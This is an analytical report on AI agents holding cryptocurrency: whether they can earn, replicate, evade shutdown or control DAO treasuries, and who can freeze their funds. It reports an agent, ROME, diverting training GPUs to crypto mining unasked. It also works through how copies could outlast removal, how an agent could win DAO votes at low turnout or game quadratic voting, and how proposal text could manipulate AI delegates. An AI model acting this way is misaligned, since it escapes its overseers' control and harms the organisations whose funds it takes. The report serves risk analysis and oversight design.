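Another speculative paper, *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), argues that an agent of this kind never dies and only goes bankrupt, since anyone can revive it with a small donation. The agent's address can still receive the donation, but a host may delete the data of a customer who stops paying. If that data included the only copy of the agent's key, the donation would be stranded too. Revival works only if someone preserves the program and the key while the agent can't pay to store them.

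### What agents can earn

The Remote Labor Index is the best available test of whether an agent could cover its costs by working. It consists of 240 freelance projects that people had already been paid to complete, in fields such as architecture, video, audio and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a client would accept it. When the index first appeared, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects, a figure Qu and colleagues cite as evidence that agents still struggle to earn money.

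That figure is out of date. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8 per cent for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3 per cent for Opus 4.8 and 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives an earlier result of 16.1 per cent for Fable 5, based on 218 of the projects.

These results allow a rough test of the condition for Level 2. The Decoder puts the total value of the projects at $144,000, or $600 each on average. If clients paid only for acceptable work, and the agent did equally well on cheap and expensive projects, it could expect this much from each attempt:

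| Model | Success rate | Expected revenue per attempt | Most it could spend per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $38 | $50 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | $50 |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $95 | $150 |

The last column lists the spending caps the Center for AI Safety set for the test. At its cap, Fable 5 would lose about $55 per attempt, while Opus 4.8 would roughly break even. The researchers chose caps that the models would not reach on too many projects, so the average cost was probably lower and Fable 5 may have made a profit. At 2.5 per cent, an agent could have expected only $15 per attempt, so within a year the condition has moved from far out of reach to near break-even.

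But this estimate leaves out several costs. The test supplied the projects, whereas a working agent would have to find and compete for clients. The test also supplied professional software and, when a project needed one, an expensive graphics processor for up to 24 hours. An agent that disappointed five clients out of six would soon have trouble finding more. The average price may also be misleading, because a few large projects raise it. Scale Labs, which helped develop the index, gives a median of $200. If Fable 5 succeeded mainly on projects of about that price, it would earn only about $32 per attempt.

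An agent could improve its odds by taking only the work it does well. Qu and colleagues rely on this when they argue that an agent needs to be profitable only in some narrow field. Scale Labs found that successes in the index's early results were concentrated in audio, image generation, report writing and data retrieval. But the agent would also have to recognize when its work was good enough, and the Center for AI Safety found that AI systems judge this poorly. Its automated judge accepted 18.8 per cent of Opus 4.8's projects, more than twice as many as the human evaluators.

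The strongest models also fell short in a more recent test. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organization, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. An agent doesn't need to meet that standard to earn $25 a day, since clients pay for plenty of work that would not get anyone hired at a research institute.

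There is little direct evidence that agents make a profit. Qu and colleagues mention one that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, which would cover $25 a day with $25 left over. The figure comes from a LinkedIn post by the agent's builder, and it does not establish that the income continued or what the posts cost to produce.

Conway's Automaton is a more direct attempt to meet the condition, since its agents are supposed to pay for their own computing or stop running. An auditor would have to separate an agent's sales to strangers from its developer's deposits and payments between related wallets to show that it supports itself. This matters because most of the x402 payments on Base stayed among linked wallets.

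### The Alibaba mining case

Mining cryptocurrency requires no clients. A miner runs calculations that help secure certain blockchains, and the network pays the miner in coins. The main cost is computing power, so mining is most attractive to someone who can use another person's machines.

An agent called ROME mined cryptocurrency while it was being trained at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. According to ROME's technical report, Alibaba's cloud firewall raised alarms about traffic from the training servers. The team first suspected an ordinary security problem, such as an intruder. It then found that the alarms coincided with periods when the agent was running code, and that the agent had diverted graphics processors to mining without being asked to.

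Mining software sends coins to whatever address has been entered in its settings. The report does not identify that address or say that any coins arrived, so it is unclear who would have received them. If the agent generated a new key on the training server, Alibaba could have read the key and taken the coins. If it copied an address from an example on the internet, the coins would have gone to a stranger. The agent could have benefited only if a later run had access to the key, and nothing in the report suggests that it had arranged this.

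The case is still good evidence that an agent can start a money-making activity without instructions. It is much weaker evidence that the agent was trying to get rich, because a system that tries many actions during training may run mining software without any plan for the coins. Alibaba paid for the computing and could have stopped the mining by ending the training run.

### Copies on new machines

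An agent with enough money would still depend on its host unless it could move to another machine. Researchers have tested parts of this ability. Allen and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and others in which existing models created a running copy of themselves on the same machine. Such a copy might survive if someone closed the original program, but not if the host turned off the machine.

RepliBench, a set of tests that the UK AI Security Institute published in April 2025, examined the harder task of spreading to outside computers. Models succeeded at many steps, including setting up rented servers, but could not complete the whole process. Identity checks were particularly difficult. A company that asks for a passport or a live video wants evidence that a person is responsible for the account, which a large balance does not provide.

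Those models are now old. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, put the success rate on its replication tests at about 60 per cent for the best models, up from about 5 per cent in 2023. It still judged them unlikely to succeed in real conditions. The models of late 2026 are stronger still, so the failures in RepliBench are weak evidence of what current models could do technically. Identity checks may remain an obstacle for longer, because a company can make them stricter. A human accomplice could pass the check on the agent's behalf, but that person could then close the account or hand it to the authorities.

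The condition that Qu and colleagues set for Level 3 is also less reassuring for the agent than it looks. Suppose that each copy starts 1.2 new ones a month on average, and that hosts remove each copy at a rate of 1 a month. New copies then appear faster than old ones disappear. But bad luck can still end a line while it is small. If these events are independent and the rates stay constant, the chance that a line starting from one copy eventually dies out is the removal rate divided by the rate of new copies:

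1 / 1.2 ≈ 83 per cent

If ten copies are running, and each has an 83 per cent chance of being shut down, the chance of shutting down all ten falls to about 16 per cent (0.83 to the power of ten). Real shutdowns are not independent, because copies that use one company's model would all stop if that company closed their accounts, and a flaw that lets investigators identify one copy would probably help them find the others.

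Copying also uses up savings faster. Ten copies that each lose $25 a day would spend $50,000 in 200 days, while a single copy would take 2,000. An agent funded by a gift can therefore run longer on one machine, where a single host can stop it, or run on several for a shorter time. Only an agent that earns a profit on each copy avoids this tradeoff, and the copies might compete for the same customers.

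### "Unstoppable autonomous agents"

In their survey, Allen and colleagues use the term "unstoppable autonomous agents" for agents that humans cannot shut down and that may also have wallets, social media accounts and other tools. Someone could release one deliberately, or an agent built for ordinary work could escape its restrictions and copy itself. The researchers warn that the harm could be severe. They point out that Anthropic's Mythos model can find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself, and that even an agent with a harmless purpose may pursue it in damaging ways. They also cite the theory of instrumental convergence, according to which systems with very different goals would tend to seek money and avoid being shut down, because both help with almost any goal.

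The survey gives no example of such an agent and says that agents cannot yet copy themselves onto outside infrastructure. That claim is based on RepliBench, so it needs newer evidence. The agents that Qu and colleagues count as partly self-sovereign mostly depend on issuing memecoins, so they are vulnerable if a platform changes its rules or buyers lose interest. An agent funded by a gift would avoid that problem, but it would still have to get past identity checks or find enough hosts that do not require them.

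The lack of a known case is not strong evidence by itself. An agent trying to survive would have little reason to announce itself, and its payments would look like those of an ordinary script. Qu and colleagues also argue that cloud companies and governments can make these agents rarer but cannot prevent them altogether, because an agent could spread across several providers and countries. This is plausible for an agent that can already copy itself reliably, but it does not explain how an agent would reach that point while a single host could still switch it off.

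An agent also doesn't have to be unstoppable to be dangerous. If it took ten companies in five countries six months to shut one down, it might do a great deal of harm in the meantime. Its money would pay for new machines during those months. Someone who could freeze the money, or persuade sellers to refuse it, could shorten that time without finding every copy of the agent.

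## Who can freeze, reverse or refuse an agent's cryptocurrency?

Several kinds of organization can interfere with an agent's cryptocurrency without having the private key. The issuer of a stablecoin can freeze it, an exchange can refuse to turn it into dollars, and the operators of some blockchains can block an address or move its funds. Their power depends mostly on which asset the agent holds. After a theft in October 2026, issuers froze about $2.7 billion in stablecoins, but the thieves kept about $2.4 billion in bitcoin and ether, which no company could freeze.

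### Why cryptocurrency might make agents more dangerous

Marino and Juels argue that cryptocurrency lets AI agents cause kinds of harm they could not cause with ordinary money, because a blockchain generally has no bank to halt payments or freeze accounts. They imagine an agent whose operator tells it to increase its holdings however it likes. The agent publishes a smart contract that runs a pyramid scheme, and three problems follow.

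"Autonomy" means that the agent can keep drawing money from the scheme, and that the contract can still take money from new victims if someone switches the agent off. "Anonymity" means that investigators may not be able to trace the contract to a particular agent, or even tell that an agent wrote it. "Automaticity" means that the contract pays as soon as someone meets its conditions. A stranger who would not trust an unknown employer might still work for such a contract, without knowing that an AI had written it.

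Marino and Juels concede that exchanges can identify customers, issuers can freeze stablecoins, investigators can trace payments on a public ledger, and some contracts have built-in ways to stop them. They also concede that the danger from AI may be overblown, and that a critic could call these familiar blockchain crimes with a new perpetrator. They reply that agents can operate in large numbers, make unusual mistakes and pursue goals that nobody gave them. These are good reasons to worry about agents, but they do not show that nobody can control the agents' money.

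Whether a company could stop the pyramid scheme depends on which asset the contract collects. If it collected USDC, Circle could block the contract's address, so it could no longer receive or send USDC. This would stop the fraud, but the victims' money would be stuck. If the contract collected ether, no company could block it this way.

### How a company freezes a stablecoin

USDC and USDT, the two largest dollar stablecoins, are balances recorded in smart contracts that Circle and Tether control. To make a payment, the holder asks the contract to lower their balance and raise the recipient's. Each contract also contains a blacklist.

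1. The police, a victim or the company's own staff identify a suspicious address.
2. The company sends a transaction that adds the address to the blacklist.
3. When the holder next tries to pay, the contract finds the address on the list and rejects the payment, even though the signature is valid.
4. The balance stays where it is until the company removes the address from the list. Tether can also destroy the balance and issue the same number of new tokens to someone else.

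The last step lets Tether take back an agent's money as well as stop the agent from spending it. Circle's contract has no equivalent function, although Circle could add one by upgrading the contract. If Circle froze an agent's address, the agent also couldn't use that address for x402 payments in USDC, because those payments go through the same contract.

Anyone can see a freeze on the blockchain. EconoTimes' *Tether Blocks Five Ethereum Addresses Holding 24.35 Million USDT* (2026) reports that Tether blacklisted five addresses in a single Ethereum block on 9 November. The blacklist entries show the addresses but not the reason for the freeze.

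Tether had frozen more than $4.4 billion by April 2026, according to yyctrader's *Tether Freezes $344M USDT in Coordination with U.S. Law Enforcement*, and more than $7 billion by early November, according to The Paypers' *Tether freezes USD 1.5 bln in USDT after Binance hack* (2026). The November figures are Tether's own. The company says it has returned about $1.2 billion of this money to victims and law enforcement by issuing new tokens. That is about a sixth of the total, though Tether had frozen over $1.5 billion of it only days earlier.

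Holders seldom get a freeze lifted. *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?*, by the law firm EMM Legal, reports that Tether has removed only 3.6 per cent of addresses from its blacklist and destroyed more than half of the USDT frozen in 2025. The firm advises people who want to challenge freezes, so it has a reason to stress how hard this is. The low removal rate doesn't show how many freezes were mistaken, since many of the holders who stayed on the blacklist may have been criminals with no case to make.

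The GENIUS Act, a US law signed in July 2025, requires companies that issue payment stablecoins in the United States to be technically able to freeze or destroy tokens, or prevent their transfer, when lawfully ordered to. The order must identify the tokens or accounts with reasonable precision and be open to review or appeal. Foreign issuers whose stablecoins are offered in the United States must also be able to comply with such orders. The act takes effect no later than 18 January 2027. An agent paying in a compliant stablecoin therefore cannot be sure its tokens are safe from a freeze, although the act does not allow officials to freeze money merely because an AI controls it.

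### What issuers could not freeze in the Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, attackers took about $6.36 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance* (2026) calls it the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. No AI agent is known to have held any of the money, but the theft is the largest test so far of who can freeze stolen cryptocurrency.

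| What the attackers had | Amount | Who could freeze it |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen stablecoins | About $2.67 billion | Tether, Circle, Ripple and World Liberty Financial |
| Frozen tokens on the Arbitrum network | 8,426 ether and 74.6 million ARB | Arbitrum's Security Council |
| Bitcoin and ether still in their hands | About $2.4 billion | No company |
| The remainder | About $1.3 billion | Depends on the asset and where it went |

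The amounts in the first three rows are TRM's, as reported in IBTimes UK's *Binance Rocked by $6.3B Crypto Heist as Hackers Drain Wallets*. The amount in the last row is the total minus the first three. Binance put the frozen assets slightly higher, at about $3 billion.

Tether says that it froze the funds within 30 minutes and that this stopped the attackers from transferring or swapping them. That can be true only of the USDT the attackers still held by then. *Binance freezes assets after $6.3 bil. heist, crypto industry's biggest* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that they had moved most of the stolen money in about 20 minutes, so they had time to exchange some of it before the freeze.

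Binance found no evidence that anyone had copied a private key. Its initial investigation suggested that the attacker used an engineer's hacked laptop to submit unauthorized withdrawals through one of Binance's systems. AIXBT's operator said the agent had lost its ether in a similar way.

### What exchanges can refuse

Thieves, or an agent with bitcoin in its own wallet, may eventually want ordinary money. An exchange usually requires a name and identity documents before converting cryptocurrency. It can also use tracing software to check whether a deposit came from an address linked to a theft.

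An exchange gains control of bitcoin when a customer deposits it, because the deposit goes to an address whose key the exchange holds. The exchange can then refuse to pay out, and may be able to return the bitcoin to its owner. Ari Redbord of TRM Labs said that further recovery from the Binance theft depends on finding the funds at exchanges in time for the authorities to secure them, according to EconoTimes' *Tether and Circle Froze About $2.4 Billion in Binance Theft Funds* (2026).

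Exchanges do not always notice or stop suspicious customers. Journalists at ICIJ, an international investigative consortium, found that an address at Binance had received more than $700,000 from accounts at Coinbase. The US Treasury has linked that address to a money launderer for the Sinaloa drug cartel. The journalists also found that a Russian who moved cryptocurrency for North Korea's weapons program had an account at the exchange HTX. These cases show that identity checks can fail even at large companies, but not how often.

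An agent without identity documents would need a person or company to open an account for it. That person or company could then withdraw the money, so the agent would lose exclusive control of its funds when it tried to convert them to dollars.

### What a blockchain's operators can do

A blockchain's rules exist only as software that its operators choose to run. If enough of them switch to a version with different rules, they can move anyone's assets without a signature.

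Ethereum's users took ether back from an attacker in 2016. That June, the attacker exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund run by a smart contract, and diverted about 3.6 million ether, then worth roughly $50 million. The fund's rules prevented the attacker from withdrawing the ether for several weeks. In July, most of the network adopted new software that moved the ether to a contract from which investors could reclaim it. Marino and Juels seem to have this case in mind when they mention that Ethereum was once "rolled back", but the new software changed who could withdraw particular balances without erasing past payments. People who objected kept running the old software, and their version of the network survives as Ethereum Classic.

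The weeks of delay made this rescue possible. After thieves took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, some people called for another intervention on Ethereum, but none followed. Within days, the thieves had converted some of the money into bitcoin and other assets spread across thousands of addresses, according to the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025). A change to Ethereum could not have recovered the bitcoin, and taking back the ether would have hurt people who had since bought it in good faith.

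Bitcoin's operators have never taken back stolen coins in this way. When thieves took 7,000 bitcoin from Binance in 2019, its chief executive considered asking miners, who add blocks to Bitcoin's blockchain, to replace the recent blocks, but decided against it.

Validators on a smaller network can act faster. In May 2025, an attacker took about $223 million from Cetus, an exchange that runs as a set of smart contracts on the Sui blockchain. Sui's validators froze about $162 million of it by ignoring transactions from the attacker's addresses. A transaction on Sui needs support from validators with more than two-thirds of the staked coins, so validators with just over a third can block it. The attacker had already moved most of the rest to Ethereum. Validators and other coin-holders then voted by a large majority for a software change that allowed the frozen assets to be moved to a multisig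 wallet without the attacker's signature.

Ethereum's validators have a harder time blocking an address just by leaving out its transactions. A different validator proposes a block about every 12 seconds. If 90 per cent of validators refuse an agent's payment, each new block still has a 10 per cent chance of including it, so the average wait is about two minutes. To stop the payment for good, a majority would also have to reject any block that contains it.

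Coinbase decides the order of transactions on Base because it runs the sequencer, the service that collects transactions and puts them into blocks. Coinbase can delay an agent's payment or leave it out, but it can't create a payment from the agent's address because it can't produce the signature. Under the design Base launched with, a user whom the sequencer ignores can submit the transaction through a contract on Ethereum instead, and Base's rules require the network to process it within about 12 hours, so Coinbase couldn't use the sequencer to freeze an agent's money permanently.

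People who can approve upgrades to such a network have much more power, because they can change the rules that protect the user. The Security Council of Arbitrum, a network that also settles its transactions on Ethereum, froze more than 8,000 ether after the Binance theft. Ether is therefore easier to freeze on some networks than on others.

### Five assets compared

Ether on Arbitrum is a bridged token. A contract called a bridge locks an asset on one blockchain, and the holder receives a token that represents it on another. The holder depends on the bridge as well as the second network. If someone empties the bridge's reserves, the token may become worthless.

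Whether anyone can freeze a memecoin depends on how its creator set it up. On Solana, creators can keep a "freeze authority" that lets them block individual holders, but pump.fun launches coins without one. GOAT launched on pump.fun, so its creator could not have frozen Truth Terminal's holding. In the nearest recent precedent, about $2 million of World Liberty Financial's token was among the assets frozen after the Binance theft. That is a company's token and not strictly a memecoin.

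| Asset | Who can freeze it | Who can return it without the key | Precedent | What it can buy without an exchange company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | In practice, nobody | In practice, nobody | Binance decided against seeking a reversal in 2019 | Goods and services from sellers who accept it |
| Ether on Ethereum | Nobody, unless most of the network changes its software | The network, by the same means | The DAO in 2016, but not Bybit in 2025 | Network fees, other tokens and some computing |
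| Company-issued stablecoin | The issuer | The issuer, if it can destroy and reissue tokens | About $1.57 billion of USDT after the Binance theft | x402 services and some computing |
| Memecoin | Usually nobody, unless its creator kept that power | Usually nobody | World Liberty's token in 2026, a partial parallel | Very little, except other tokens |
| Bridged token | Often whoever can upgrade the network or the bridge | Often the same people | Arbitrum's freeze of ether in 2026 | Fees and services on its own network |

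The assets that are hardest to freeze are often less convenient for an agent to spend. A stablecoin holds its value, and sellers on x402 price their services in it. Bitcoin's price can fall sharply, and fewer sellers may accept it. An agent that holds a memecoin usually has to find a buyer for it first.

### Speed, detection and jurisdiction

Freezes are often slower than thefts. In September 2024, Tether, TRM Labs and the blockchain Tron set up a joint unit to freeze criminals' USDT. TRM described freezes within 24 hours of a police request. That is fast for an investigation, but too slow to stop money that moves in minutes. The unit closed in August 2026 after slow responses and poor coordination, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Coin Insider's *Tron, Tether and Chainalysis Launch Task Force to Freeze Stolen USDT Faster*. Its replacement, launched on 12 November with the tracing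 company Chainalysis, has not published a target time for freezes.

A slow freeze may still work against an agent that saves money to pay for its own computing. If the agent has $50,000 in a stablecoin and spends $25 a day, a freeze that takes a month to arrange still locks more than $49,000, unless the agent moves the money first.

Detection is likely to be a bigger obstacle. Binance knew at once that its money was gone and which addresses had received it. An agent that gets its money from gifts or honest work has no victim to report it. Marino and Juels worry that an agent could use ordinary trading to fund an attack that nobody discovers until it is too late. Even an issuer willing to freeze such an agent's money would have no reason to look at its address.

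The companies involved also answer to different governments. Tether says it works with more than 360 law enforcement agencies in 73 countries, but a voluntary arrangement with one agency does not oblige an exchange elsewhere to cooperate. Even within one country, an official needs legal grounds to act, and it is not generally a crime for a program to hold money.

Marino and Juels also point out that an agent that buys computing directly with cryptocurrency may not need an exchange, where identity checks are most common. Sellers can still refuse an address they know to be dangerous, but they may not know who is paying.

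### How different is a bank account?

An agent can use a bank account only through a person or company, because banks have to identify their customers. Allen and colleagues list freedom from this "human-ownership model" and low fees as possible advantages of cryptocurrency for agents' payments. Marino and Juels consider that freedom part of the danger.

A company that gives an agent access to $10,000 in the company's bank account can remove that access and keep the money. The bank can freeze the account, and the police know whom to question. If the agent instead has $10,000 in ether controlled by a key that no human can read, there may be no named customer and nobody who can take the ether back.

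The contrast with money in a bank is weaker for most commercial agent wallets. If a company keeps an agent's USDC with Coinbase, the account has a named holder, Coinbase can block payments, and Circle, which issues USDC, can freeze the tokens. In one respect the agent's money is easier to stop than money in a bank, because two separate companies can intervene.

Banks can't always recover a transfer either, once a fraudster has withdrawn the money. A bank also may not know that an agent is choosing the payments, and a person who wants an agent to do harm could lend it an account. Cryptocurrency customers sometimes get their money back even when the transfer isn't reversed. Binance, for example, promised to use its own funds to cover all losses from the October theft.

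Marino and Juels are therefore right about an agent that holds the only key to its bitcoin or ether. Their argument is much weaker for stablecoins, which x402 and other systems designed for agents mostly use. Even with stablecoins, though, it still applies to harm that an agent has already done. A freeze can stop a thief from spending stolen USDC, but it cannot undo a crime that the agent paid someone to commit.

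### Would the proposed remedies work?

Marino and Juels distinguish agents that developers deliberately connect to a wallet from agents that learn to use cryptocurrency by themselves. Some of their remedies can help only with the first kind.

One way to keep control of an agent's cryptocurrency is to hold it in a multisig wallet that requires a human's signature as well as the agent's. As with a split key, a human whose signature is always needed can block any payment, but humans can recover the money only if they have enough keys to sign without the agent. The multisig does not control payments from any other wallet that the agent creates and persuades someone to fund.

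Human signers also need to know what they are signing. Bybit lost cryptocurrency from a wallet that required several people's approval. According to TRM Labs' *North Korea Stole 76% of All Crypto Hack Value in 2026* (2026), the attackers had compromised the software Bybit's staff used to sign, so the signers approved a transaction different from the one on their screens. An agent that prepares both a payment and its description could mislead its owner in the same way. A separate device that reads the transaction directly would reduce this risk.

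A kill switch would let a person stop a smart contract that an agent has published. In the pyramid scheme, a switch could prevent new victims from paying in, and a withdrawal rule could let existing victims recover what was left. But the contract has to include both functions from the start, unless someone can upgrade it. A developer can require both in the tools an agent uses, but an agent that writes its own contract can leave them out. Whoever controls the switch could abuse it, and becomes a target for thieves.

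Marino and Juels also suggest reversible payments. A token could give a victim several days to dispute a payment before it became final, which would have helped Lobstar Wilde's developer. Sellers would have to wait for their money or risk losing it after delivering the goods. Many sellers of services that cost a few cents and take a second would probably refuse such a token.

Monitoring could help with both kinds of agent. Exchanges and tracing companies could watch the addresses of known agents and look for patterns that suggest a program is in control. Chainalysis has used payments to AI vendors to identify scam operations that appear to use AI. It found that these took in an average of $3.2 million each, compared with $719,000 for the others. Part of the difference may be because larger gangs are more likely to buy AI tools. This method is more reliable for finding customers of AI companies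 than for finding independent agents, because a payment doesn't show whether a human or an agent made it.

Issuers could also ask for proof of human approval, such as a face scan, before allowing an unusual payment. This would make a stablecoin harder for an unsupervised agent to use, but Marino and Juels acknowledge that an agent might deceive a person into approving. Issuers would need to collect sensitive data from people who currently use their tokens without an account.

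Finally, they want developers to test models before release. The tests would check whether a model with a wallet runs scams, hides its payments or tries to copy itself, and whether a model without a wallet can work out how to get one. These tests are important because ROME, the agent Alibaba was training, began mining cryptocurrency without being asked to. A company could use them to catch such behavior before it gives a model money or internet access, while it still has full control. The tests would help less with models that anyone can download, since someone could retrain a model after it had passed and connect it to a wallet without telling the original developer.

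## Can an AI run an organization whose treasury no human controls?

A decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) is a group that keeps its money in smart contracts and usually votes on how to spend it. Some developers want an AI to decide instead. In the best-known attempt, an investment fund called ai16z whose token was once worth more than $2 billion, people could still move the fund's money. Many DAOs also keep human signers or councils that could overrule an AI. Even without them, a large language model would not have sole control, because it runs outside the blockchain and somebody has to deliver its answers to the treasury.

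### How a DAO spends its money

Suppose a DAO has $5 million and a member wants it to pay a software company $500,000.

1. The member publishes a proposal, which contains an explanation for voters and often the exact transaction the treasury would make.
2. Token-holders vote, usually over several days. In the most common system each token carries one vote, and holders can delegate their votes to someone else.
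3. If enough tokens take part and a majority approves, the proposal passes. Many DAOs then impose a waiting period before payment.
4. A smart contract makes the payment automatically, or the human signers of a multisig wallet make it.

A DAO's vote binds its treasury only if a contract carries out the result. Allen and colleagues report that trusted signers often manage DAO treasuries through multisig wallets. Those signers could refuse a payment that members approved, or make one that members never saw.

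Many DAOs also have a security council, a small group that can overturn a vote it suspects of fraud. Someone may also hold an upgrade key, which lets them replace the treasury's contract. A council that can only cancel payments can stop an AI from spending the money but cannot take it. Someone with an upgrade key can do both by installing a contract that sends everything to a new address.

### An agent with 12 per cent of the tokens

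An AI agent may need surprisingly few tokens to win a vote. Suppose a DAO has issued 10 million tokens and an agent controls 1.2 million of them, or 12 per cent. It proposes to pay $500,000 to an address it has chosen. Only 2 million tokens vote, including the agent's, and everyone else votes no. The agent still wins with 60 per cent:

agent's share of the vote = 1,200,000 / 2,000,000 = 60 per cent

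| Turnout | Tokens voting | Agent's share of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1,500,000 | 80% |
| 20% | 2,000,000 | 60% |
| 24% | 2,400,000 | 50% |
| 40% | 4,000,000 | 30% |
| 100% | 10,000,000 | 12% |

With its 12 per cent holding, the agent can win alone whenever turnout is below 24 per cent. CoinOtag's *Near Protocol Plans AI Delegates to Represent DAO Members* (2025) puts average turnout at 15 to 25 per cent in many DAOs, so the agent would win most votes there on its own. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward Web 4.0* that three to five human voters can already decide most votes at Compound and Uniswap, two large DAOs. They found no DAO that limits the voting power of AI agents.

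Suppose the DAO also has a two-day waiting period and a council of seven people, any five of whom can cancel a payment. If five sign a cancellation, the $500,000 stays in the treasury. But the agent can submit the same proposal next week and vote down everyone else's proposals. This may create a deadlock in which neither the agent nor the council can spend anything. Members could end the deadlock by voting in larger numbers, or someone with an upgrade key could change the rules.

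Some DAOs try to limit large holders with quadratic voting, which gives each holder votes equal to the square root of their tokens. The agent's 1.2 million tokens would then give it about 1,095 votes. But if it spread the tokens evenly over 1,200 addresses, each address would have about 32 votes, for a total of almost 38,000. Software can create addresses at almost no cost, so quadratic voting needs a way to tell whether many addresses belong to one holder.

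### Advisers and voting delegates

Proposals for AI in DAOs differ in how much has to happen after the AI produces its answer:

| Role of the AI | What it does | What else has to happen before money moves |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Summarizes or drafts proposals | People vote, and a contract or signers pay |
| Voting delegate | Votes for token-holders | The proposal wins, and nobody with a veto cancels it |
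| Treasury manager | Trades or pays within limits | Nothing, if the payment is within the limits |
| Sole executor | Makes the final decision | Nothing except the contract's own checks |

Few projects go beyond the first role. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) classified 855 projects that combine agents with blockchains, of which 750 had usable descriptions. Only ten described agents as participants in governance, including ai16z and Governatooorr, a voting delegate from the Autonolas project. The count relies on the projects' own descriptions, so it may overstate how many agents had a say.

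An AI adviser can make voting easier. *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026) describes systems that summarize proposals, recommend votes to different kinds of member and flag proposals whose code does not match their text. AgentDAO turns a plain-language request into a transaction that a DAO can execute, according to *SoK* (2025). An adviser has no formal power, but members who cannot read the code depend on its summary. If it misdescribes a payment, they may approve something they did not intend.

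Lane Rettig, a researcher at the foundation behind the NEAR blockchain, has worked on "digital twins", AI delegates that would learn what a member wants and vote accordingly. CoinOtag describes three planned stages: chatbots that advise, delegates that represent groups, and finally one delegate for each member. The system was still in development in October 2025. Rettig said that a human should always be "in the loop", according to MEXC's *Near Foundation Plans AI Delegates to Solve DAO Voter Apathy*.

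Members of NEAR's governance body, House of Stake, would not have to rely on such a delegate. House of Stake's *Delegates and participants* says that anyone with veNEAR, its voting token, can vote directly. *HSP-XXX*, a proposal to create a due diligence team under House of Stake's Security Council, says that no independent body checks proposals for integrity before members vote. AI delegates would therefore have to judge unvetted proposals, some of which might contain text meant to manipulate them. House of Stake has since announced research with Stanford OpenLab on AI agents and human oversight. *Stanford OpenLab x House of Stake* says that the community will evaluate any prototypes, so the partnership does not itself give an AI any power over the treasury.

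Personal delegates could raise turnout, which would make it harder for one agent with 12 per cent of the tokens to win. But if most delegates used the same model, a single misleading sentence in a proposal might sway thousands of votes.

*DAO-AI* (2025) compared simulated AI votes with the outcomes of real DAO votes and found that they matched about 93 per cent of the time. This is not very reassuring, because if 90 per cent of proposals passed, a program that always voted yes would match 90 per cent of the time. How the AI votes on the rare proposal that would empty the treasury matters more.

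Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, has suggested that AI could improve DAO governance, according to the news summary *Vitalik Buterin proposes using AI to strengthen DAO governance*. But in a September 2025 post on X, he opposed simply letting an AI hand out money, warning that applicants would fill their submissions with text designed to trick it. He preferred to let anyone enter a competing model and have a human jury spot-check the results. People would then still decide which models to trust.

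### Agents that manage a treasury

Treasury work includes many small decisions that would be tedious to put to a vote, such as paying suppliers or moving idle cash. Gong expects agents to take over parts of it because they can respond at any hour, but warns that a manipulated agent can move assets quickly.

*Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which agents managed vaults containing real money. On each call, the model had to buy, sell or observe. A separate set of rules, unchanged throughout the trial, could reject an invalid trade. People had therefore decided in advance what the agents could do. The paper's main claim is that an agent's reliability depends on such controls as well as on the model. The trial allowed only one vault per wallet, which makes the vaults more like personal trading accounts than an organization's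 treasury.

Even if its model works well, an AI-run investment fund can also lose money to people who know its trading strategy. Allen and colleagues explain that anyone can copy a published strategy or trade ahead of it, and that insiders can still do so if the strategy is secret. An insider who knows that the fund will soon buy $1 million of a small token can buy some first, then sell after the fund's purchase raises the price. The insider profits at the fund's expense without overruling the AI or touching the treasury. One proposed remedy is to run the strategy inside a TEE and add random changes to the trades, so that even insiders find them hard to predict.

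### Who controlled ai16z?

The fund ai16z, named in imitation of Andreessen's firm, launched on Solana on 24 October 2024. Castro (2026), in *ElizaOS Founder Declares Token "Dead" Due to Lawsuit Settlement*, writes that the fund's promoters presented it as a venture-style fund run by AI and invited token-holders to propose and vote on investments. The fund's founder, Shaw Walters, also created the ElizaOS agent framework, whose name the project later adopted.

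Allen and colleagues put the peak value of all its tokens at $2.7 billion and the peak value of the assets it managed at $22.9 million. The two peaks may have come at different times, but buyers were clearly paying for much more than a share of the treasury. Many presumably believed the AI or its software would become valuable.

Doubts about the AI's role appeared almost at once. Protos' *Marc Andreessen’s crypto-trading AI breakthrough is human-operated* reported in October 2024 that humans were behind the fund. According to ClaimDepot's *They Named It After a Top VC Firm*, token-holder Gorka Pikabea alleged in a proposed class action on 20 April 2026 that Walters and other insiders controlled a fund they had marketed as the work of an independent agent.

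The parties settled, so no court ruled on the allegation. Walters called the claim "ridiculous" and said the project could not afford to fight it. The Block's *Eliza Labs founder declares native token 'dead,' winds down foundation* (2026) reports that the team transferred the remaining treasury to a group of holders.

This transfer is better evidence of who controlled the money than the marketing or the complaint. By August 2026 people could give away the whole treasury to settle a dispute, which they could not have done if only an AI could move it. The AI may still have chosen some investments, and *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* lists ElizaOS among projects whose agents trade automatically. The Defiant's *Eliza Labs' Shaw Walters Says ai16z Token Is 'Dead'* put the token's remaining market value at about $305,000.

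Botto is an art project that the German artist Mario Klingemann helped launch in 2021. Its AI earns money for the organization by producing images, but token-holders govern the organization by voting on which images to sell and how to use the proceeds.

### Designs for an AI with the final say

*QOC DAO* (2025) sets out three steps towards an organization in which AI makes every decision. In the third step, several agents score a proposal against a list of weighted criteria, each imitating one group of stakeholders. The DAO accepts the combined score as final, without human oversight.

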